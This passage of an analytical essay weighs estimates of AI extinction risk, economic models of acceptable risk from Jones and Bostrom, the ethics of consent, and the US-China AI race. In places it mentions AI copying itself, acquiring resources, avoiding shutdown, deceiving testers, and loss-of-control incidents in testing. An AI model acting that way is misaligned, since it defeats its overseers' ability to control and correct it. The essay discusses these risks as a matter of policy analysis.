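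AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its lead researcher, Katja Grace, still described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Researchers' opinions may have shifted since 2023, at least about what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. In 2023, 35 percent said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 39 percent said faster progress would. The two questions are too different to measure the change, and neither asks for a probability.

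### Superforecasters against AI experts

AI researchers aren't necessarily good at prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine expertise with forecasting skill in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages. The organisers rewarded them for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy, which gave them good reason to engage with each other.

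They still ended up far apart. For the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, Grace and colleagues give these medians from the tournament:

- superforecasters: 0.38 percent
- experts on nuclear and biological risk: 2 percent
- AI experts: 3 percent
- general experts on existential risk: 4.75 percent

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but it is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 10 percent. No group's median came near Musk's range, even though the groups were forecasting for more than seventy years rather than five or ten. All the groups answered before ChatGPT was released.

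The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller project with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The worried group were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12 percent.

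After weeks of reading and debate, neither group had moved much towards the other's view. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about 1 percentage point.

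The sceptics and the worried group disagreed less when the organisers asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So the sceptics did see a serious risk from AI, but mainly doubted that disaster would come within the century. They would presumably doubt even more that it could come by 2035.

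### Why the groups disagree

Estimates differ partly because surveys ask different people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent for extinction or severe disempowerment before it began, compared with 16.2 percent among researchers whom AI Impacts had asked a similar question two years earlier. The organisers had changed the wording and offered ranges instead of letting respondents write in a number, and AI had advanced a lot in the meantime, which could also explain some of the difference. But the simplest explanation is that people who expect AI to go well have less reason to attend an event about extinction.

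Most people who work on AI safety chose the job because they thought the danger was serious. That doesn't make them wrong, but it means that a poll showing they are worried is little evidence of how serious the danger is.

Forecasters also have different starting points. A superforecaster tends to start with how often similar things have happened, and every prediction of the end of the world has so far failed. A worried AI researcher is more likely to start from the fact that humans control the planet because they are smarter than other animals, and to ask why anything smarter would leave them in charge. Both starting points are reasonable. A forecaster who is persuaded to go from one in a million to one in a thousand has raised their estimate a thousandfold, yet would still seem dismissive to someone who started at one in three.

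*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Only about a fifth had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for many different goals, and the least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Similarly, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome.

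The link between studying the matter and worrying about it may exist because people who find an argument silly at first hearing rarely go on to read the literature. The sceptics in the Institute's debate are a better test of whether study makes people worried. They spent weeks on the arguments, with well-informed opponents to answer their questions, and their estimate stayed at about one in a thousand.

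Incentives also affect the answers, though not all in the same direction. Employees of AI companies may own shares that would lose value if governments took the danger seriously, while a safety researcher's funding depends on the danger being real. Forecasting tournaments are meant to avoid this by paying for accuracy, but nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers of the 2022 tournament therefore rewarded people on long-range questions for predicting what other participants would say. This gives people a reason to think carefully about other views, and perhaps also to keep their own forecasts close to everyone else's.

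Questions that ask forecasters to predict other people's answers are also easy to misread. An early LEAP report presented one result as a 23 percent probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the panel had estimated what share of its members would later say that progress had been rapid. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Institute corrected the wording after a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum objected.

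### Who has been right so far

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but the 2022 tournament also included short-term questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute published an assessment of these in September 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance by then, and the experts 8.6 percent.

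Overall, neither group was clearly more accurate on the short-term questions, some of which were about subjects other than AI. The participants who scored best did not give noticeably higher or lower estimates of the long-term risk than the others. The scores therefore don't show whether to believe 0.38 percent or 3 percent.

The experts on the newer LEAP panel also expected slower progress than the AI companies did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

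The tournament forecasters' errors about AI progress are a good reason to distrust low estimates that assume AI will improve slowly. They matter less for low estimates that rest on other grounds, such as a belief that alignment will turn out to be manageable, because a forecaster can misjudge how soon AI will prove theorems and still be right about whether it will kill people. The LEAP results suggest how large the correction might be. The median expert puts the chance of that kind of catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, a big increase that still leaves a 90 percent chance of avoiding it.

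### The case against using the numbers

Hinton does little to defend his own estimate. He has called such probabilities wild guesses and told CNN that the people who offer them are "just giving you their gut feeling". Ibrahim won't go beyond "not zero" for the same reason, and she attributes her refusal to being an engineer.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this case most fully in a July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecast deserves trust if it is based on one of three things. The first is a reference class, a large set of similar past cases, such as the accident records of other drivers that an insurer uses. The second is a tested theory, such as the theory of how asteroids move that an astronomer uses to predict an impact. The third, for forecasts that rely on judgment,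 is the forecaster's track record on similar questions.

They say nobody has any of these for extinction by AI. No species has previously built something cleverer than itself, and no theory lets anyone calculate what a superintelligence would do. A good record of forecasting elections and wars doesn't show that a forecaster can judge events that have never happened. They conclude that the estimates are feelings expressed as numbers, and that a government shouldn't restrict what people do on that basis.

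Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* includes a joke that Hubinger's figure was just below the New York Jets' odds of reaching the 2026 playoffs. The percentages are similar, but the Jets' odds are more reliable because bookmakers have decades of football seasons to learn from and lose money if their odds are bad.

Track records are especially weak evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events. Tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many questions. Forecasting f when the true probability is p adds an expected penalty of (f − p)². A forecaster who says 1 percent when the true probability is 0.01 percent overstates the risk a hundredfold, but the added penalty is only about 0.0001. Giving a fair coin a 55 percent chance of heads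 adds 0.0025, about 25 times as much. A person could therefore exaggerate every small risk in a tournament and still finish near the top.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of these numbers is a measurement, but their argument applies as much to an estimate of 0.01 percent as to one of 15 percent. A government that treats the risk as negligible is also relying on an estimate it can't justify. As Carlsmith points out, people's actions amount to bets. Licensing a new model, or declining to require tests for it, makes sense only if the danger is below some level, and that level is harder to challenge when the government doesn't state it.

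Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that are worth having whatever the odds, such as better defences against cyberattacks. That works well for measures with few drawbacks. It is less help in deciding whether to pause AI development, which would have major drawbacks that are probably worth accepting if the risk is 20 percent but not if it is 0.1 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that subjective estimates are still useful for setting priorities, and that the danger deserves serious attention when many knowledgeable people, including some who built the technology, consider it substantial. This seems reasonable as long as "substantial" isn't treated as a precise figure such as 15 percent.

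The experts' disagreement suggests that there is no strong evidence either that AI is safe or that it is about to kill everyone, since such evidence would probably have moved people who spent weeks debating the question closer together. A person who can't tell which group is right shouldn't simply adopt the lower number, because giving the worried group's 20 percent and the sceptics' 0.12 percent equal chances of being correct produces an overall probability of about 10 percent, the bottom of Musk's range.

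But that result depends on which kind of average is used. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, gives about 1.5 percent. Statisticians have arguments for both. One very worried person can raise the ordinary average a lot, while one very confident sceptic can lower the geometric mean to a similar degree.

### What Musk's figure adds to Hinton's

Musk took his range from Hinton in March 2024, so their two entries in the table should not count as separate estimates. Musk's agreement still adds a little evidence, since he has owned an AI company, talks to the people who run the others, and could have rejected the number.

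Hinton's own range is partly second-hand as well. In 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent, but gave a lower figure in public because other people thought the risk was lower. That is a sensible way to treat disagreement, but it means Musk was agreeing with a compromise between Hinton's view and those of people who disagree with him. Anyone who averages Musk's number with everybody else's is therefore counting some of those opinions two or three times.

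The figure has become even less precise as others have repeated it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Musk's estimate at 10 to 30 percent, Axios puts it at around 20 percent, and *The Economics of p(doom)* groups him with Altman and Amodei at about 10 to 25 percent.

Musk seems to have supplied the timeframe of five to ten years himself. It makes his forecast much more alarming than Hinton's, which covered thirty years, and Musk's dates for new technology are usually too early. Over Hinton's thirty years, the figure is one eminent scientist's gut feeling, well above what most surveyed AI researchers and nearly all superforecasters would say, and well below what some people at the leading companies now say in public.

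## Whether the expected benefits justify the risk

Musk has given two reasons to carry on despite a 10 to 20 percent chance of annihilation. On *Verdict* he called the glass "80 to 90% full", and in 2026 he told The Economist that he could see no way to stop AI. He has never set these out as a formal argument, but they fit together like this:

1. Extreme prosperity for everyone is 80 to 90 percent likely.
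2. That prosperity would be very large.
3. Nobody can stop AI.
4. So people should go ahead.

The benefits of AI have to justify its risk only if somebody can stop it. Otherwise there is no decision to justify, and the odds of prosperity only affect how optimistic people should be. Whether the risk is justified depends on how good the prosperity would be as well as how likely it is. Few people would risk a 10 percent chance of losing their house for a 90 percent chance of winning $100. Musk says that people perhaps shouldn't press a stop button, because abundance is the most likely outcome, but he leaves out how good the abundance would have to be to justify the risk.

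When Minton Beddoes asked whether he would board one of his own rockets at those odds, Musk began his answer with "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it". The "yes" more likely meant that he saw her point than that he would board, because the rest of the sentence is about a passenger who is already in the air.

Some people would board such a rocket if it was going somewhere wonderful enough, but they would be volunteers, and an explosion would kill only the people on board.

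### How much richer people would have to be

Purely as an illustration, suppose that extinction has a value of zero and that without AI people would keep consuming goods and services at today's level. Suppose also that a year of life is worth v = 6 times a year's consumption, which is roughly what American policy implies. Officials value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, and average consumption is around $40,000 a year.

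If p is the chance of extinction, x is how many times richer the survivors become, and u converts consumption into well-being, the gamble breaks even when

(1 − p) × u(x) = u(1)

The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Here u(x) = 6 + ln x, and the equation gives x = exp(vp/(1 − p)). People would have to become about 1.9 times as rich to make up for a 10 percent risk, and 4.5 times as rich for a 20 percent risk.

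Economists use a number called relative risk aversion to measure how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. It is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, each doubling of wealth adds half as much well-being as the one before. Well-being is then u(x) = 7 − 1/x, where x is wealth as a multiple of today's. Well-being today is v = 6, and it approaches 7 but never reaches it as wealth grows, so even unlimited wealth can improve life by only a sixth. No amount of wealth would justify a risk above 1/(1 + v), or about 14 percent.

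| Chance of extinction | Times richer, risk aversion of 1 | Times richer, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 3 |
| 14% | 2.7 | 43 |
| 15% | 2.9 | Impossible |
| 20% | 4.5 | Impossible |

With the steeper curve, the limit on acceptable risk falls within Musk's range. Someone who believes 10 percent could accept the gamble if AI made everyone three times as rich, but someone who believes 20 percent should refuse it however rich AI made everyone. Assuming a bigger boom wouldn't change this, because Musk already expects a world where anyone can have anything they can think of.

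The limit also depends on how much a person already has. In the same example, with a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the average could accept a risk of up to 29 percent in return for unlimited wealth, while someone who consumes ten times the average should accept no more than 1.4 percent. If Musk's preferences are like other people's, he has less to gain from abundance than almost anyone.

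### Faster growth and longer lives

The value of 6 and the two utility curves come from an economist at Stanford. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked when a society that cares about everyone's well-being should keep developing AI and when it should stop. In his first model AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it. It should continue as long as

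yearly risk × v ≤ growth rate

Because v rises as people get richer, they eventually have too much to lose to keep taking the risk. With a risk of 1 percent a year and logarithmic utility, they should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should never start under either utility function.

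Jones acknowledges that he made up the yearly risks. Musk's figure, which works out to between 1.05 and 4.4 percent a year, can be used instead. With v at 6 and growth at 10 percent, the highest acceptable risk is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Only a risk near the bottom of Musk's range, spread over the full ten years, is below that. A risk of 4.4 percent a year would be worth taking only if the economy grew by more than 26 percent a year, which few economists would expect, though Musk might well.

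The second model is closer to Musk's gamble. Everyone takes the risk once, at the start, and if humanity survives, it keeps the benefits permanently. Jones compares this with a world without AI in which consumption still grows by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| What AI brings | Risk aversion | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
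|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 10% growth | 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 10% growth | 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The highest risk worth taking for unlimited consumption is 7.1 percent here, about half the 14 percent in the simpler calculation, which assumed that people who refuse the gamble would get no richer. Here they grow 2 percent richer each year, which doubles their wealth in 35 years. Musk's whole range is above this limit, unless extra money keeps benefiting people much more as they get richer than these curves assume. Jones doubts that it does. With logarithmic utility, unlimited consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion he finds unappealing.

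If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the limit on acceptable risk rises to between 26 and 31 percent at the higher levels of risk aversion, and Musk's gamble becomes acceptable. A third car adds little for someone who already has two, but an extra century of life doesn't lose its value in the same way, because it is the same kind of good that extinction would take away. The best case for Musk's gamble therefore depends on medical advances, and very little on robots that supply free goods.

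That case assumes that only AI can deliver the extra century of life. Jones compares it with a world where the death rate never improves. If ordinary medical research, or AI much weaker than superintelligence, could eventually extend lives as much, people would be risking extinction only to get longer lives sooner.

Jones's model also gives people only two choices, to take the gamble or refuse it forever. Tom Houlden's extension of the work, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the option of pausing. In August 2025 he corrected a mistake in his code, and the new results show that pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

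### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the medical case much further. He did more than almost anyone to make extinction by AI a respectable subject, so the paper surprised many people who had learned about the danger from him.

Bostrom objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine changes radically. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill him, but who will certainly die without it.

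His simplest model counts only years of life. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, so that they died mostly from accidents and violence, they would live about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk of extinction below 97 percent. Even if AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent, well above Musk's range.

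The 97 percent figure shows the weakness of using life expectancy as the only test. By the same arithmetic, a treatment that killed 97 out of 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years each would be an improvement, since 4,200 years is more than the 4,000 the 100 people had left in total. Hardly anyone would want a doctor to offer it. Bostrom accepts that people may value their next ten years more than ten years in the distant future, and points out that few would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. He allows for this in later models, which support somewhat more caution.

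He also writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. In a note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that anyone working out the best date, all things considered, would have to include important factors that the paper leaves out.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the disclaimer a kind of deniability clause, because Bostrom chose which question to publish on first and which to leave for a future that may never come. Häggström also doubts that the model describes what people want. He expects that most people would find it bizarre to be asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a good chance of living to 1,000. Häggström is 58, and Bostrom's model implies that older people should be keener than younger ones to launch early.

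### How long to wait

Bostrom's paper is more useful on delay than on the yes-or-no question, since almost nobody proposes giving up superintelligence forever. Waiting lets safety researchers reduce the risk, but some people die before they can benefit. If the risk is 20 percent, the top of Musk's range, the best wait in his basic model depends on how quickly research reduces it:

- If the risk falls by 1 percent of its level each year or less, launch immediately.
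- If it falls by 10 percent a year, wait eight months.
- If it halves every year, wait 2.6 years.
- If it falls by 90 percent a year, wait 1.3 years.

Very fast progress calls for a shorter wait than moderately fast progress because the work is finished sooner. If the risk halves every year, it would fall to about 3 percent by the launch date. So under the model, a 20 percent risk would be worth taking if the only alternative were to give up superintelligence, but not if a couple of years' work would remove most of the risk.

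In the model behind these dates, 2.5 percent of people die each year. At a risk of 20 percent, a fifth of them would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so a year's delay means a net loss of about 2 percent of the population. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than about 2 percentage points a year.

But an annual death rate of 2.5 percent is too high for the near future. Bostrom gets it by assuming 40 years of remaining life and giving everyone the same chance of dying each year, regardless of age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. At the real death rate, waiting would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by about half a percentage point a year, and the eight-month wait in the list would grow to several years.

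The timing of a delay may matter as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after somebody has built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. He advises moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This works only if the developer can keep control of the system during the pause. If the main danger is an AI that escapes or deceives people during testing, pausing at that stage is dangerous.

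Safety tests would be of limited help in deciding when to end the pause. In the paper's model, they can usually identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. A developer's system could pass them and still carry a risk anywhere in Musk's range.

### People who don't exist yet

As its title indicates, Bostrom's paper is about existing people. It leaves out everyone who might be born later, who were central to his earlier work. There he conservatively estimated that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. If their lives count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about 12,000 times as many lives as there are people alive today. A delay of decades would then be worth accepting to reduce the risk, as Bostrom himself argued in 2003.

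In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley note that this reasoning would require humanity to reduce existential risk even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices, which democratic governments can't ask of their voters. They think governments don't need this reasoning, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

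Binder's 2021 paper *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* counts the future more moderately, weighing the one-time danger of launching advanced AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In the model, selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk, which is worrying if a few of them make the decision.

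Giving more weight to the future also lowers the limits in Jones's model, as long as AI doesn't lengthen lives. For unlimited consumption and a risk aversion of 2, the limit falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91 percent, because fewer deaths mean more people alive in every future generation, and the model counts all their well-being. In a simpler example from the same paper, a fixed number of people are born each year, so doubling lifespans doubles the population. Someone who only adds up well-being would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction to achieve that.

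It is hard to believe that anyone should accept a 50 percent chance of human extinction on these grounds. The result comes from treating extinction as a loss of years of life, which enough extra years elsewhere can offset. Jones mentions that many people see a 10 percent chance of extinction as worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although a given person is equally likely to die either way. If 10 percent of people died, the survivors could have children and carry on with what humanity was doing. People who care about humanity continuing should set a lower limit on the risk than any in these models.

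### Consent and accepted risks

A heart patient signs a form consenting to the risk of treatment, but nobody has asked humanity to consent to the risk from AI. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver does at least ask for consent before taking the risk.

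Medical rules on consent are hard to apply to a whole planet. If each person had a veto, one refusal would stop any large project, but without vetoes some people would face the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström proposes collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know something about it. In his later essay, he suggests that companies should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

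Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that people often put others at risk without asking. Drivers may run somebody over, and anyone who stops for a chat may pass on the flu. These examples show that imposing a risk isn't always wrong, but they don't justify a 10 percent risk of destroying humanity, because drivers impose tiny risks on one another under traffic laws that voters can change. The better objection to requiring consent is that delay also kills people who haven't agreed to it. A 75-year-old with cancer might reasonably want to take the gamble now, but a majority of healthy young people could vote to make her wait.

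Regulators have long limited the danger people may face from technologies they didn't choose, and those limits are far lower than Musk's figure. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbour's existing risk of accidental death, or about one chance in 2 million a year. The lowest yearly risk implied by Musk's estimate, 1.05 percent, is about 20,000 times as high. Even if he has overestimated the danger a thousandfold, the risk would still be about 20 times the nuclear safety goal.

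The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on airliner systems, Advisory Circular 25.1309, says that any failure that would cause a crash should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. A 10 percent risk of AI destroying humanity over ten years averages about 1,200 in a billion per hour, and everyone in the world would be exposed to it.

The comparison with reactors and aircraft isn't entirely fair to AI. Engineers can calculate the odds of an accident from tested parts and decades of operation, while the figure for AI is a guess. The possible benefits of AI are also much larger, since they could include another thousand years of life. Regulators let dying patients take dangerous drugs, as Bostrom's analogy would suggest, but they expect the manufacturer to provide evidence of the benefits as well as the risks. Nobody has yet shown that superintelligence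 would cure ageing.

Some people have stated the highest risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his limit at 2 percent and called it his "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sold his soul to the devil. He reasoned that AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström declines to give a figure but considers the present risk far above his limit. He also warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If each new model carried a separate 2 percent risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases, and the leading companies could together release that many quite quickly.

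### Whether anyone can stop it

Musk told The Economist, "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't." That is probably true of him or any other individual. If he closed his AI company, its competitors would hire the staff and carry on. But governments and companies might still be able to stop AI by acting together.

Other things Musk said in the same interview suggest that governments could slow AI down. His plan for companies to test each other's models relies on governments being able to restrict a dangerous release. When Minton Beddoes reminded him that the American government had used the threat of export controls to hold back Anthropic's Mythos, he said it should have that power. He also said that progress depends on chips and electricity. Chip factories, data centres and power stations are large, expensive and hard to hide, so a government that wanted to slow AI down could start with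 those. His later support for Amodei's call to slow down would make little sense if no one could control the speed.

Even if stopping AI is possible, it could go badly. Bostrom lists many ways a pause might backfire. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leapt forward when it ended. A pause that came too early might discredit later ones, and a temporary one might become permanent, or require so much surveillance that it led to tyranny.

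How likely these problems are depends on who carries out the pause. Bostrom prefers that the leading company use some of its lead for safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the leads are only a few months long. A government moratorium could last longer but might exempt the military. An international ban could cover the military too if inspectors could enforce it, but it would be more likely to become permanent. He sees some promise in a short agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

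The claim that AI "cannot be stopped" is therefore mostly a prediction about what other people will choose, and it can be self-fulfilling, since each company can point to the others as proof that stopping is hopeless. The prediction may be correct, especially while the United States and China each fear that the other will get ahead, but some of the people making it could prove it wrong through their own choices.

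Suppose that it is correct. There is still a lot to decide, because, as Musk told Minton Beddoes, people can try to make the bad outcome less likely. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the assumption that somebody will build advanced AI and asks what it would be worth paying to make it safer. His main case assumes that:

- AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, about ten years from now.
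- Money can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, and future generations are worth nothing.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of national income on the problem every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. That much spending is consistent with what people already pay for safety. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's share of a year's national income. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of national income when they faced a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

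The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption about how much safety a trillion dollars would buy, which nobody knows. Jones therefore ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of national income, but in a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it. Counting one future generation, equal in size to the present one, raised the main figure from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

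These calculations assume a risk far below Musk's. When Jones let the risk vary between zero and 10 percent, the bottom of Musk's range, the average rose to 20.7 percent of national income. Someone who believes that AI is unstoppable and has a 10 to 20 percent chance of killing everyone should therefore want a very large safety programme, unless they think money can't help. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for one.

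## Cruz's argument that America must build it first

Musk says that nobody can stop AI, while Cruz argues that America could stop developing it but China wouldn't. Cruz made this argument on 10 September 2026, the day after his appearance on *The View*, when Dasha Burns of Politico raised some politicians' calls for a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for one in a letter to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, citing recent loss-of-control incidents during testing, as Londoño (2026) reported for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

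Cruz replied that a pause was impossible because the Chinese were going at full speed, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español's *Si van a ser robots asesinos, que sean estadounidenses* (2026). In *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*, Kovacic Gonzalez (2026) reports that Cruz said most technology leaders think the United States is about six months ahead, and that the Chinese aren't adopting safeguards. He argued that if the government shut down the American AI industry, China would catch up in six months and then pull far ahead, and America would have no tools to defend itself.

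Cruz also claimed in September 2025 that AI is coming whether people like it or not. Together, these claims lead to the conclusion he first stated on his podcast, that if there are going to be killer robots, they should be American.

The "if" in Cruz's remark matters, and RT's translation keeps it, while Kovacic Gonzalez has Cruz saying flatly that there will be killer robots. If killer robots were certain to exist, most Americans would presumably share his preference about who owns them. But that preference is no reason to do something that makes killer robots more likely. It supports building AI first only if the robots are coming whatever America does, and at much the same risk.

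Cruz isn't against all rules: in the same interview he called Coxon's post frightening and said there should be limits if AI poses a real risk of catastrophic harm. He also hasn't quite said that Musk's odds are acceptable. GovTech's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*, a Houston Chronicle article from 2025, reports that he judged the risk worth taking to beat China, but that seems to be the reporter's reading of the podcast. The transcript in PolitiQuote's *We're in a race to win AI* shows that Cruz moved straight from Musk's answer to the AI race.

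### The six-month lead

Cruz's figure is about right. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American government, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by then.

CAISI (2026) gives each model a capability score and each task a difficulty score, and a model's chance of success depends on the difference between the two. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 had an even chance. CAISI then draws a trend line through each country's best models and measures how many months apart the lines are.

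DeepSeek's own results made the model look only about two months behind. CAISI isn't neutral in a race between America and China, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public, which are harder for developers to train for.

GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released six weeks later, in June, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as an American model from the previous December, a lag of six months. On cybersecurity, the lag was only four months. Part of the difference from the eight-month estimate comes from the method. New models arrive in jumps, so matching a model to its nearest American equivalent can give a different answer from comparing trend lines. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 considers comparing trend lines the best approach. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks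 AI progress, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to 14.

Reports that China has nearly caught up usually give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October.

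These percentages depend heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a set of high-school mathematics problems, close to the 99.5 percent scored by Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent.

The same thing happened to a whole ranking at the end of October, when Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, added harder tasks to its index. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (Qi, 2026), a Chinese entrepreneur's article on why American models are ahead again, reports that no Chinese model was left in the top ten. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had ranked fourth on the old version but scored 47 on the new one, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they measure whether a model can do long and difficult work.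 In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put China's possible lag at up to nine months.

These comparisons cover only released models. If Musk is right that Anthropic holds back its best models for months, the real lead could be longer, unless Chinese companies do the same.

### What a pause would do to the lead

Cruz's arithmetic holds if America stops AI development completely and China's progress continues unchanged. China would then catch up in six months, which is more or less what a six-month lead means. A three-month pause would leave America three months ahead.

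Chinese progress would probably slow too if American companies stopped releasing better models. Chinese companies have learned partly through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Qi and Ahmed both connect the wider gap to American efforts to prevent this. Without new American models to distil, Chinese companies would have to do more of the work themselves. They could still overtake America eventually, but it might take much longer than six months.

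This also weakens the claim that AI is coming whatever America does. The country in front has some influence over when it comes.

There are also many measures short of a shutdown. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, argued in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country could strengthen AI safety without losing the race. Requiring a few weeks of tests before each release would use up some of a six-month lead, but not most of it.

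### Chinese safeguards

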